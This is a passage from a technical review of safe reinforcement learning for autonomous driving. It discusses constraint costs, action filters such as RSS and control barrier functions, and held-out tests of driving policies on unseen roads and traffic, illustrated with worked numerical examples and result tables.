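| PPO, continuous | 1.04 | 0.34 | 51.3 |

The constrained cars, which used learned weights, went further, stayed closer to the centre and collided less than the cars with fixed weights. With continuous control, the gain in distance is uncertain because the results varied widely. Both constrained versions still exceeded the collision limit, by factors of 8.5 and 2.5, so learning the weights didn't enforce the constraint.

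These results support using constraints to save engineering work. An engineer with a new road can keep the limits and retrain, instead of searching for weights by hand. The results don't show that one trained policy suits many scenarios, since the multipliers still depend on the road the car trained on. The limits may also need adjustment. When the team tightened the lane limit from 0.75 to 0.5, the car deviated less but covered a shorter distance, and the right compromise may differ between a narrow street and a wide one.

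After training the policy in simulation, the team tested it in a robot car on a small loop, a zigzag and a loop with obstacles. They report, with a video, that the car adapted and drove smoothly despite differences in lighting and obstacles. The paper does not give collision counts for these runs or compare the car with a fixed-weight one, so it is unclear whether the constraint helped the policy transfer.

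### What a time-to-collision cost leaves out

A proxy cost can be informative in one scenario and useless in another. Suppose a cost of 1 applies at every step when time to collision is under 3 seconds. The ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, 25 metres behind a car travelling at 10. The gap is closing at 5 metres per second, so time to collision is 5 seconds and the cost is zero. Two seconds later, the gap is 15 metres and time to collision is 3 seconds. The cost begins to apply just after that, when gentle braking of about 0.8 metres per second squared can still prevent a crash, so the policy gets a useful signal well before the danger becomes serious.

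Now suppose the ego vehicle is 45 metres from a junction, still at 15 metres per second, with an empty lane ahead. A car approaches from the left at 10 metres per second and is 30 metres from the point where their paths cross. Both will arrive in 3 seconds. If the cost function includes only vehicles ahead in the same lane, time to collision is infinite and the cost is zero. The other car enters the ego vehicle's 3.5-metre-wide lane less than 0.2 seconds before impact. Even braking at 8 metres per second squared would slow the ego vehicle by only about 1.4 metres per second in that time.

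One fix is to measure time to collision for vehicles in every direction. Rong and colleagues do this by dividing the distance to each neighbouring vehicle by its relative velocity. This works for the crossing car if relative velocity means the rate at which the distance is shrinking. The two cars are 54 metres apart in a straight line and approaching at 18 metres per second, which correctly gives 3 seconds.

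But the same formula produces false alarms on an ordinary two-lane road. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, an oncoming car 60 metres away has a time to collision of 2 seconds, although it will pass safely in the opposite lane. With 720 evenly spaced oncoming cars an hour, the ego vehicle would meet one every 2.5 seconds. Each would trigger the cost for the last 3 seconds of its approach, so the cost would apply at every step, however carefully the ego vehicle drove. A Lagrangian method would keep raising the multiplier, but the policy couldn't reduce the cost except by staying off the road. A designer who tested the formula only on a motorway, where nearby vehicles all travel the same way, wouldn't discover this problem.

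### Simple costs and early warnings

An event cost means the same thing on any road, but an agent has to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing. In the SMARTS experiments by Li, Kooij and Spaan, the five methods compared had between 739 and 5,513 collisions and road departures per scenario during training.

They nevertheless argue for keeping costs minimal. Their reward was the distance travelled plus 30 for reaching the goal, and their cost was 10 for a collision, leaving the road or the planned route, or driving on the wrong side. All of these except leaving the planned route also ended the episode. They tried several more elaborate designs and found this one worked best.

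One alternative was to base the cost on time to collision or on a risk field, which assigns a level of danger to the space around each vehicle. Both measures sped up learning at first but led to worse final performance. The paper suggests that they focus on particular kinds of conflict and may discourage the car from exploring other solutions. For example, a car penalized for every short time to collision might never learn that it can safely pass close behind a vehicle that is leaving its lane.

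Another alternative was to assign minor violations a lower cost than collisions. The cars then learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding other vehicles. Suppose a collision has a cost of 10 and leaving the road has a cost of 5. If staying on the road carries a 30% chance of a crash, its expected cost is 3, so the car stays. If the chance is 60%, the expected cost is 6, so the car leaves the road. The same costs can therefore produce sensible driving in easy traffic and bad driving in difficult traffic.

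Equal costs may not be enough to prevent this. Hu and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to both collisions and leaving the lane, but cars trained with EPO still left the lane to avoid other vehicles. Leaving the lane ended the episode, while a collision apparently did not, since unconstrained PPO averaged a cost of over 15. If a car would otherwise have several collisions, it could therefore reduce its total cost by leaving the lane early. It would lose 5 points of reward, but the lower cost could outweigh that loss if the penalty were high enough.

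Li, Kooij and Spaan describe these trials briefly and give no figures for the rejected designs. They also tested each design in the scenarios used for training, so the trials are evidence that proxy costs can lead to worse policies in familiar traffic. They attribute this to a built-in bias towards certain conflicts, which suggests that proxy costs might do even worse in unfamiliar traffic. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same car with both kinds of cost and moving it to new traffic.

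Rare costs also lead to poor estimates. In separate robot navigation tasks, Li, Kooij and Spaan found that the program underestimated future cost early in training, so the robots exceeded their limits. They identify this underestimation as the main obstacle in tasks with rare costs. If dangerous scenarios are uncommon in the training traffic, the program has even less data on the situations where it needs a good estimate.

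An event cost depends more on the training traffic than its definition suggests. The policy chooses actions using learned estimates of how likely each one is to lead to a collision later, and that likelihood depends on how other drivers react. If the simulated drivers always brake for a car that pulls out, the policy will learn that pulling out is unlikely to lead to a collision, which will be wrong among drivers who don't brake.

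The event cost can even depend on other drivers' mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that LSTC's cost at roundabouts and intersections came mainly from collisions at entrances and centres, which they attribute to other vehicles hitting the ego vehicle while it waited to give way. The same policy would presumably have a lower cost among more attentive drivers.

LSTC combines an event cost with warning signs. Its long-term constraint limits the expected total of collisions and lane departures. Its short-term constraint requires every state in a short stretch of driving to satisfy safety rules on speed, time to collision and heading. A neural network is trained to classify whether a stretch satisfies these rules. Each constraint has its own multiplier. On the 20 unfamiliar maps, LSTC completed 91% of its drives at an average cost of 1.31, compared with 63% and 2.56 for PPO-Lagrangian, which has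 only the long-term constraint.

The stretch checked was always five steps long, or half a second at a tenth of a second per step. In that time, a vehicle at 30 km/h, the average speed of the surrounding traffic, travels about 4 metres. Half a second may be enough for a car cutting in from the next lane, but crossing a junction takes several seconds. Checking a longer stretch would give earlier warning but would depend more on predictions of what others will do. Hu and colleagues left adjusting the length to different scenarios for future work.

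### Fixed cost functions and missing information

Rong and colleagues object that fixed cost functions assign similar costs to similar states, even in scenes that require different driving. They apply this criticism to FNI-RL, an earlier driving method that subtracts a "fear" score from the expected reward, because the score depends on the present state rather than the action's consequences.

A fixed cost function can give two scenes different costs if they differ in a variable it uses. Suppose a neighbouring vehicle is 4 metres to the left of the ego vehicle, and both are travelling at 10 metres per second. A fixed rule might extend each vehicle's path along its current heading for 3 seconds and assign a cost of 1 if their centres come within 2 metres of each other. If the neighbour is going straight, the distance stays at 4 metres and the cost is zero. If it is heading 8 degrees towards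 the ego vehicle, it moves sideways at 1.4 metres per second, the distance falls below 2 metres after about 1.4 seconds, and the cost is 1. The same rule gives the two scenes different costs because the state includes the neighbour's heading.

Before the neighbour begins to turn, its heading is the same in both scenes, so no function of position, speed and heading can distinguish them, whether the function is fixed or changes with the traffic. The car would need more information, such as a turn signal, the markings on the neighbour's lane or a record of its recent slowing. Rong and colleagues responded with a system that recalculates the cost as the scene changes, but the system also observes each neighbour's distance, bearing, relative velocity and heading. A fixed rule could use the same information.

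Many driving policies receive much less information. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the car received 30 range readings, 9 numbers about its own state and position, and 10 distances to points along its route. One set of range readings contains no speeds, so a parked vehicle 20 metres away looks the same as one crossing the road at that distance. If the 30 readings are evenly spaced around the car, they are about 10 metres apart at the maximum range of 50 metres, so a car can fit between two of them.

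Information can also disappear when traffic becomes denser. Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, point out that many networks accept only a fixed number of vehicles as input. If a car's network accepts five and the car reaches a junction with eight other vehicles, three of them are missing from its observations. A constraint trained in light traffic would then fail at the busy junction even if its cost function and limit were right for both settings.

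The order of the list can cause a similar problem. An ordinary network may choose different actions when the same vehicles are listed in a different order, and five vehicles can be listed in 120 orders. At a junction, the order can change abruptly from one step to the next as vehicles come and go. Leng and colleagues replaced the fixed list with an attention mechanism, a type of network that accepts any number of vehicles and learns which ones matter most. They report that this improved their car's performance at junctions without traffic lights. The mechanism changes what the policy can learn from its surroundings and doesn't require a cost limit that varies with the scene.

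The criticism of FNI-RL doesn't apply to a standard CMDP either. A CMDP limits the expected total of future costs, which depends on the action even if each cost depends only on the state. Steering towards a turning car raises the expected total because it makes a later collision more likely. But the program learns this expectation from the training traffic. If no neighbour ever turned across the ego vehicle in training, nothing in training linked a neighbour's heading to danger, even though the heading was in the program's observations.

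Rong and colleagues have a stronger case against boundaries estimated from recorded driving. If such a boundary stays fixed, it keeps any peculiarities of the recorded drivers. Their experiments don't settle how much this matters, because they compare complete systems that differ in many ways and calculate the results from training episodes. A more direct test would keep the constraint fixed, add the missing facts to the observations, retrain the car in the same traffic and check whether the transfer gap shrinks.

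Some differences between kinds of traffic aren't visible in a single observation, however detailed. Two approaching drivers may have the same position, speed and heading, but one will slow down for a merging car and the other will speed up to close the gap. If the car observes only the present moment, its constraint must use the same margin for both. A car could learn something about local drivers by watching how they have reacted over the past minute, and a fixed cost function could take that record as an input.

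## Why action filters depend on assumptions about other drivers

An action filter has to accept or reject the ego vehicle's next action before an approaching driver slows down or speeds up, so its designer must decide in advance what other drivers might do. The designer can base this assumption on physical limits, statistical predictions or traffic rules. In each case, the filter guarantees safety only in traffic where the assumption holds.

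### How a filter decides

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, built an action filter for turning at an unsigned junction. At each time step, the policy can wait or set off at an acceleration of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second squared. The filter works in four steps.

1. Predict where each other vehicle will be, assuming it holds its speed. Add 2 metres for detection error and an allowance that grows the further ahead the prediction looks.
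2. Predict where the ego vehicle will be under each acceleration, until it has finished the turn.
3. Mark an acceleration as unsafe if the ego vehicle's region overlaps another vehicle's at any moment.
4. Let the policy choose among the accelerations that remain, or wait. If none remains, the car waits.

Researchers call this masking, because the filter removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) distinguishes masking from replacement, which substitutes a verified action such as full braking, and from projection, which moves the proposed action to the closest safe one. The earlier motorway filter used projection.

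The guarantee from Isele and colleagues is only probabilistic, and it assumes that other drivers follow a known distribution and aren't trying to cause a crash. In their worked example, the safety margin is 15 metres and a car's predicted position has a standard deviation of 5 metres. The driver's choices contribute 4 metres and noise contributes 3 (4² + 3² = 5²). If the driver gives way by 8 metres, the noise must exceed 23 metres before the car leaves its margin. The probability of this is at most 3²/(2 × 23²), or 0.9%. The same formula gives a bound of 2% for a driver who doesn't react and 9% for one who closes the gap by 8 metres. With ten vehicles nearby, each bound is ten times as high.

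The policy had no collisions during 20,000 simulated training runs. But only about 360 new vehicles appeared per hour, and the clock for each attempt started when the filter first found a safe action. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long the car would wait in dense traffic.

### Planning for everything that is physically possible

Reachability analysis considers every position another vehicle could reach, not just the most likely one. In the earlier junction example, the ego vehicle could clear the lane in 3.1 seconds, just before a car 50 metres away arrived at a steady 50 km/h. If that car might accelerate at 8 metres per second squared, it could arrive in 2.2 seconds, so the filter must reject the crossing. The filter could approve the crossing only if the other car were more than 80 metres away.

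Exact reachability calculations are impractical in traffic. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the limit for dynamic programming, the standard method, at six continuous state variables. Xu and colleagues use five to describe one car (two for position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle), so two cars need ten.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff simplify the safety check by considering only two escape manoeuvres. Their filter follows each proposed action for 0.4 seconds, then has the car either brake fully to a standstill or accelerate fully out of the junction before stopping. It approves the action only if this whole path avoids every area that another vehicle could occupy. This prevents the ego vehicle from causing a collision, provided that no vehicle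 accelerates or brakes at more than 8 metres per second squared. The guarantee excludes collisions that other drivers cause by breaking traffic rules.

Tests of the filter used recorded traffic from three junctions in Aachen, with a separate policy trained at each. They covered the full filter and each of its two parts separately: a lane check, for following and changing lanes, and a junction check, for crossing. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the car reached its goal, with the rate of collisions it caused in brackets.

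| | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full filter | 30% (0%) | 25% (0%) | 29% (0%) |
| Lane check only | 76% (1.9%) | 55% (4.6%) | 71% (2.4%) |
| Junction check only | 43% (4.5%) | 30% (4.9%) | 52% (2.4%) |
| No safety check | 66% (4.1%) | 44% (7.2%) | 75% (1.4%) |

The full filter eliminated these collisions, but the car reached its goal in fewer than a third of scenarios. The junction check seems to be the main reason, since on its own it reduced the success rate at all three junctions, while the lane check alone raised it at two. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the low success rate mainly to the conservative settings needed for the guarantee.

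### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No filter can protect a car against everything. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car surrounded by others on a wide highway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The paper's rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aim instead to ensure that the car never causes an accident, and they allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers, within stated limits.

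For a car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at B or less.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels 21.5 metres during the response time and reaches 23 metres per second. It then needs 23²/8 = 66.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The required gap is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 63 metres.

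In dense traffic, the gap might be only 30 metres. RSS then requires the ego vehicle, once its response time has passed, to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the distance is safe. If the front car holds its speed, the braking takes about 1.2 seconds and slows the ego vehicle to about 15 metres per second, which forces the cars behind to react. At 20 metres per second, a lane of 5-metre-long cars would carry about 1,060 cars an hour if they all kept a 63-metre gap, compared with about 2,060 if they kept a 30-metre gap.

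The result depends heavily on the two braking values:

| Own braking, at least (m/s²) | Front car's braking, at most (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | no limit | 87.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 62.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 29.6 |

An engineer could make the 30-metre gap acceptable by setting both values to 8, which might be reasonable on a dry motorway if the ego vehicle has good brakes. But suppose that on a wet road the ego vehicle can brake at only 4, while a front car with better tyres brakes at 6. If both are travelling at 20 metres per second and the ego vehicle takes 1 second to respond, it hits the stationary front car at about 7 metres per second, even if it doesn't accelerate before braking. The cautious setting would have prevented this crash, but it would also have rejected the 30-metre gap on the dry motorway. Some filters adjust their thresholds during a drive, but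 a fixed setting is the same on both roads.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this trade-off and propose that regulators choose the values, possibly with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. They also note that the rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that the car-following rule prevents collisions within its model, but such a proof can't establish that the chosen values are right for a particular road.

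### Control barrier functions and empty feasible sets

A control barrier function limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary queue at 20 metres per second, and the margin may shrink by at most 10% every tenth of a second. The car covers 2 metres in that time, so the filter doesn't intervene until the margin is down to 20 metres. One step later, the margin is 18 metres and the car may travel at no more than 18 metres per second. Slowing by 2 metres per second in a tenth of a second requires braking at 20 metres per second squared, far beyond what an ordinary car can do, so the feasible set is empty. At a realistic 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it could no longer stop in time when the filter first intervened.

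Reducing the permitted shrinkage to 4% solves this problem. The car starts slowing 50 metres from the edge of the margin and never needs to brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. But in slow traffic, at 8 metres per second, the same setting makes it start slowing 20 metres from the edge, although it could stop in 4. The original 10% would have been adequate at that speed.

A barrier function keeps the car safe only if, at every future step, the car's brakes and steering allow some action that satisfies the function's condition. Xu and colleagues call this property recursive feasibility. Filters that check only one step ahead often lack it in dense traffic, where vehicles approach each other quickly. Their filter calculates the margin along a path on which every vehicle brakes to a standstill. In the queue example, this would require a margin of at least 25 metres at 20 metres per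 second and at least 4 metres at 8 metres per second, with the same settings.

Filters differ in what they do when they find no safe action. The filter from Isele and colleagues keeps the car waiting at the junction, which works because the car hasn't set off yet. When the filter from Krasowski and colleagues can't verify any new action, the car carries out the escape manoeuvre attached to the last approved one. That manoeuvre remains safe as long as the original assumptions hold. According to Xu and colleagues, one filter based on barrier functions makes an emergency stop, with no guarantee that stopping is safe.

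The action filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) checks the distance to the vehicles ahead and behind in the car's own lane and in the next one. If all four distances are too short, the filter permits only "Idle", which holds the current speed, because accelerating would worsen the danger ahead and braking would worsen the danger behind. But if the car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 5 metres per second, holding its speed does not slow the approach. The filter still permits Idle, although none of the distance checks shows that it is safe.

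The choice of constraint can also prevent the set of allowed actions from being empty. The earlier filter, which required a fixed 20-metre gap, had no useful action when the ego vehicle was 12 metres from a stationary queue. With the values from the first RSS example, a stationary car needs a gap of only 2.6 metres behind another stationary car. RSS also defines what to do when the gap is too short, which for a stationary car is to stay where it is.

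### Rules written for motorways and rules for junctions

Traffic rules let a filter exclude some of what other drivers could physically do. If the ego vehicle has priority, for example, the filter might assume that a driver on the side road will give way. Without that rule, the filter would treat the junction as blocked whenever another car could reach it in time. Krasowski and colleagues left a fourth junction out of their main experiment because their filter ignored signs and traffic lights, and the car mostly stood still there. They report that preliminary tests at this junction support adding urban traffic rules to make the car less cautious.

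A filter can only use a traffic rule that is written in a form a program can check. Researchers have formalised motorway rules as a separate set. Krasowski and colleagues, for example, take their definition of a lane from a 2020 formalisation of interstate rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. They list adding all urban rules to the filter as future work. A filter with only motorway rules cannot determine who goes first at a junction. It might approve pulling out because no rule forbids it, which is the same specification failure as with the two-second headway. If it instead rejects every action that the rules don't cover, the car will stay at the stop line indefinitely.

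RSS uses principles, such as "Right-of-way is given, not taken", that apply to more kinds of road. Engineers still have to define each principle precisely for the geometry of a junction.

Even on motorways, a filter can need separate definitions for different road layouts. Yan and colleagues designed their distance checks for a two-lane road and then extended them to multi-lane driving, merging and exiting. The distance formula stayed the same, but they had to specify how each new layout mapped to the two-lane model. On a slip road, for example, the filter treats the nearest motorway lane as the adjacent lane. In the merging zone, it also has to account for the merge being the only permitted lane change.

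### Boundaries estimated from old traffic

A designer can also use recordings to estimate what other drivers might do. Suppose the cars in a set of motorway recordings never brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. Using that as the front car's maximum in the RSS example gives a required gap of 37.6 metres. If cars near a junction sometimes brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap should be 62.6 metres, so the filter allows the ego vehicle to follow 25 metres too closely. The masking filter from Isele and colleagues has a similar weakness, because they fitted its growing error allowance to data on how far real movements departed from a constant-speed prediction.

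Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, estimated the safe boundary with a neural network. They ran an existing driving policy in simulation and labelled each state by whether a collision or road departure followed. A second network estimates whether the car can still recover. If the policy seems headed for a failure that can still be avoided, the system adjusts the planned path until the danger has passed.

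The original policy failed in 244 of 1,708 test scenarios from nuPlan. With the adjustments, the car avoided 117 of those failures but failed in 13 of the 1,464 scenarios the original policy had handled safely. In about 42 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, the system never intervened, either because it did not detect the danger or because it calculated that recovery was impossible.

Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the car safe if every disturbance leaves it in a recoverable state. The proof assumes exact boundaries, but the car uses networks to estimate them. The labels also depend on how other vehicles behaved in the simulated scenarios, as do a policy's estimates of future cost. The tests use only nuPlan scenarios, so they can't show how much this dependence matters in other traffic.

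### Whether a filter can overfit

A filter derived from physics and worst-case behaviour needs no training scenarios, so it can't overfit to them. In new traffic, it may be too cautious or its assumptions may not hold, but an engineer can inspect those assumptions beforehand. The Aachen results support this argument. With one set of physical limits, the filter kept the ego vehicle from causing collisions at all three junctions, and the vehicle's success rates in training and test scenarios differed by less than two percentage points. The filter's main problem was excessive caution, which already occurred in the training scenarios.

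*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a safety filter on a poorly trained policy in four simulated scenarios. Without the filter, the policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions; with it, there were none. The collisions were with road boundaries, which don't move or react, so the experiment shows that the filter can handle different road shapes but doesn't test assumptions about other drivers.

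Xu and colleagues tested their filter with several interacting vehicles on real maps of a roundabout and an intersection. It prevented every collision the unsafe policies would have caused and always found an admissible action. The alternatives collided, lost their guarantee or resorted to full braking far more often. In another test, based on recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the filtered policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

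This filter achieved safety without the heavy loss of progress seen in Aachen, but it relies on a much stronger assumption, that every vehicle cooperates and broadcasts its position, speed and route without delay. Human drivers don't do this. The filter from Krasowski and colleagues doesn't require cooperation. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different roads and policies, but a filter that can rule out more behaviour by other drivers needs to stop the car less often.

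Even with a filter, a policy can be poorly suited to new traffic. The filter changes the policy's actions but not what the policy has learned, so the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions and the filter may have to intervene constantly. Xu and colleagues address this by retraining the policy on unfamiliar maps with the filter active, which lets the policy adapt without collisions.

A tester can look for invalid assumptions without waiting for a crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses its formal model to derive monitors that check whether simulated cars behave as the model requires. On a real road, a similar monitor could record every time a front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum. If this happens often in a new city, the required following distance is too short there.

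## Tests on unseen roads and traffic in simulation

An engineer can read an action filter's assumptions from its formulas, but not a learned policy's assumptions about roads and drivers, which lie in the weights of a neural network. The usual check is a held-out test, in which the tester sets some scenarios aside, trains the policy on the rest, and compares its driving on the two sets.

### How MetaDrive generates its maps

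The early evidence on constrained policies comes from *MetaDrive*. Its simulator builds each map from seven types of road block: straight road, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-intersection and four-way intersection.

1. Pick a block type at random, then pick its details at random, such as the number of lanes or the sharpness of a bend.
2. Turn the block so that one of its open ends joins an open end of the existing road.
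3. Keep the block if it doesn't overlap the road already laid. Otherwise, try another.
4. After a set number of failed tries, remove the previous block and continue from there. Stop when the map has the required number of blocks.

The other cars on these maps follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets each car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, so these cars react to the ego vehicle. The researchers divided the generated scenes into a training set and a test set and trained cars with PPO and SAC on different numbers of maps. Cars trained on a single map drove much better there than on the test maps. As the number of training maps grew, success on the test maps rose and crashes fell, until the cars drove about as well on the test maps as on the training maps.

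Part of the explanation is that a small set of training maps can leave out some types of road. If all seven block types were equally likely to be placed, a map of three blocks would have no roundabout 63% of the time, so a car trained on one map would probably never encounter a roundabout. With ten such maps, the chance that none has a roundabout is about 1%.

The test maps come from the same generator as the training maps, so they test new arrangements of familiar parts. A car could pass the test and still fail at a kind of junction that the generator doesn't build.

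### Constrained and penalised cars on unseen maps

For its safety experiments, *MetaDrive* scattered broken-down vehicles and traffic cones along the road. Each collision had a cost of 1, and the car could keep driving afterwards. The constrained algorithms had a cost limit of 1 per episode. For comparison, the team trained cars with a shaped reward, which subtracts the cost from the reward and has no limit or multiplier.

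One experiment varied the number of training maps for PPO-Lagrangian and for PPO with a shaped reward. After training on few maps, both methods had a high cost on the test maps, even when their training cost was low. Training on more maps narrowed the gap between training and test cost for both methods.

A Lagrangian method can't correct this gap, because its multiplier is updated using only training cost. But the shaped-reward car overfitted too, so the constraint can't be the whole cause. The paper doesn't compare the sizes of the two methods' gaps, so it's unclear whether the constraint made overfitting worse.

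A second experiment compared more algorithms on unseen maps after 500,000 training steps. The last column below shows the cost per completed drive, which is the average cost divided by the success rate.

| Method | Test cost | Success rate | Cost per completed drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, shaped reward | 3.38 | 80.1% | 4.2 |
| PPO, shaped reward | 3.33 | 20.7% | 16.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian (limit 1) | 1.90 | 71.4% | 2.7 |
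| PPO-Lagrangian (limit 1) | 1.82 | 47.7% | 3.8 |
| CPO (limit 1) | 1.71 | 21.0% | 8.1 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 1.00 | 1% | 100 |

All three constrained methods exceeded their cost limit, by 71% to 90%. The test measures the same cost that the limit applies to, so this excess is a compliance failure. Some of it may have already existed in training, if an algorithm had not brought its cost down to the limit after 500,000 steps. That is less likely for SAC-Lagrangian, which the paper describes as satisfying its constraint during training.

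The constraints still made the cars safer on unfamiliar roads. SAC-Lagrangian had a 44% lower cost than SAC with a shaped reward, but its completion rate was 9 percentage points lower. PPO-Lagrangian had a 45% lower cost than PPO with a shaped reward and completed more than twice as many drives.

CPO had the lowest cost of the three constrained methods, but it completed only a fifth of its drives. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across the five training runs.

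The imitation policy's average cost exactly matched the limit set for the constrained cars, yet it reached its destination in only 1% of drives. It had no constraint, so poor learning explains the result, but a feasibility failure would produce similar figures. A low success rate can therefore suggest a feasibility failure but not confirm one. The test is weakest at detecting specification failures. Collisions add to the cost, but near misses change neither the cost nor the success rate.

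### From generated maps to recorded streets

The researchers took cars trained with PPO on different numbers of generated maps and tested them on 100 Waymo scenes recorded on real streets. In these scenes, training on more maps no longer improved performance.

This fits the earlier analysis of scenario mixes. Adding generated maps shifts the training mix toward the generator's mix, which may be no closer than the original training mix to the one on Waymo's streets.

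The team trained SAC cars on five sets of 100 scenarios, of which 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% were recorded. Success on the Waymo test rose with the recorded share. Since every set was the same size, the improvement came from the kind of scenario, not the number. Success during training fell as the recorded share rose, which suggests that the recorded scenes were harder to learn.

When the researchers trained SAC only on recorded scenes, more scenes again improved the test results. With more than 100 training scenes, the cars did slightly better in testing than in training. The researchers suggest this is because they selected the test scenes by hand, while the training scenes included noisy and invalid cases.

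The move from generated to recorded scenes changed both the road layout and how the other cars behave. In the Waymo scenes, the other cars replay their recorded paths without reacting to the policy's car, so a policy that had learned to rely on others braking would do worse there even on identical roads. Training on one recorded collection and testing on another, with background cars that behave the same way in both, removes this difference.

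The Waymo experiments had no cost limit and compared success rates, so they can't show whether a policy would exceed one. A low success rate could mean that cars crashed, left the road or ran out of time.

### When more scenarios made driving worse

Rietsch, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Driver Dojo*, found a case where variety seemed harmful. Their benchmark generates roundabouts, intersections and motorways, and fills them with 200 types of driver. The types differ in 34 characteristics, including how closely they follow, how impatient they are and how likely they are to overlook another vehicle at a junction. Cars ahead of the ego vehicle sometimes brake without warning.

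The researchers trained cars on either 100 or 10,000 scenarios and tested them on unseen ones. They used PPO and two algorithms that estimate the reward following each action: DQN (Deep Q-Network) and FQF, which estimates the whole distribution of possible rewards. These were the results at intersections:

| Algorithm | Crashes, 100 scenarios | Crashes, 10,000 scenarios | Completed, 100 scenarios | Completed, 10,000 scenarios |
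| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 21% | 54% | 59% | 35% |
| PPO | 24% | 35% | 56% | 44% |
| FQF | 16% | 18% | 56% | 51% |

Across intersections, roundabouts and motorway entries, the cars trained on 100 scenarios had the lower crash rate in eight of nine comparisons and the higher completion rate in seven. Many of the differences are small, and each result comes from only two training runs, but the pattern clearly differs from the one *MetaDrive* reported.

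Rietsch and colleagues suggest that their networks may have been too small, or that a very wide range of scenarios made each training update too noisy. Too little training on each scenario is another possibility. They list one million training steps of 0.2 seconds each, or about 56 hours of driving. Divided among 10,000 scenarios, that is 20 seconds per scenario, compared with 33 minutes for 100 scenarios. They didn't vary the size of the network or the length of training, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

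*Driver Dojo* sets no cost limit, so its results can't show whether a car exceeded one. It reports crashes and completed drives separately, which reveals how many drives ended in neither. On motorway entries, FQF trained on 100 scenarios crashed in 10% of drives and completed 30%. In the remaining 60%, the car ran out of time or left the route. Only running out of time would suggest that the car found no acceptable way to proceed, but the published rates combine the two outcomes.

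*SafeBench* (2022), another early platform, divides testing between separate programs. One runs the driving algorithm, a second generates the test scenarios and controls the pedestrians and surrounding vehicles, and a third calculates the scores. A tester can therefore change the traffic while keeping the driving algorithm fixed. The platform can detect only the failures that its scores measure, so a tester looking for compliance failures would need to include the policy's own cost and limit.

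### Choosing which scenarios to add

The kind of variety can matter more than the amount. In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025) staged three dangerous motorway situations. In the first, the car ahead slows down. In the second, a car cuts in from the next lane and then slows. In the third, which they call a cut-out, the car ahead changes lane and exposes another vehicle braking hard.

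Their system, SAD-RL, chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lane or braking hard, and a separate controller carries it out. An action filter blocks manoeuvres that it judges likely to end in a collision or off the road. The researchers trained the policy on different collections of scenarios and measured how often each version reached its goal, in percent:

| Training scenarios | Recorded motorway | Braking car ahead | Cut-in | Cut-out |
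| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (holds speed and lane) | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None (acts at random) | 64 | 53 | 46 | 24.5 |
| Recorded motorway only | 88 | 52 | 61.5 | 16 |
| Braking car only | 70 | 95.5 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| Cut-in only | 68 | 62.5 | 69.5 | 25.5 |
| Cut-out only | 68 | 62.5 | 56 | 61.5 |
| All three staged types | 70 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 54 |
| Staged types, including easy cases | 76 | 86 | 68 | 60 |
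| Staged types, easy cases and recordings | 82 | 94.5 | 69.5 | 75 |

The recorded motorway scenarios, from the highD dataset, were so easy that a car could reach its goal in 92% of them by holding its speed and lane. A car trained only on those recordings reached its goal in 16% of cut-outs, less often than a car acting at random, while a car trained on cut-outs reached it in 61.5%. Testing only on held-out highD recordings would not have revealed how poorly the first car handled cut-outs.

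The car trained on all three dangerous situations did worse in each than the car trained on that situation alone, although the differences for cut-ins and cut-outs are within the margin of error. Results improved when the same number of staged scenarios included some that a car could survive by doing nothing. Adding 300 recorded scenarios raised the success rate in cut-outs from 60% to 75%, even though training on the recordings alone had produced the worst result there. Perhaps ordinary driving teaches the policy when not to make an emergency manoeuvre, but the experiment doesn't test this.

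The margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the staged situations, which had 200 tests each, and about 13 for some of the highD results, which had only 50. Small differences in the highD column could therefore be due to chance.

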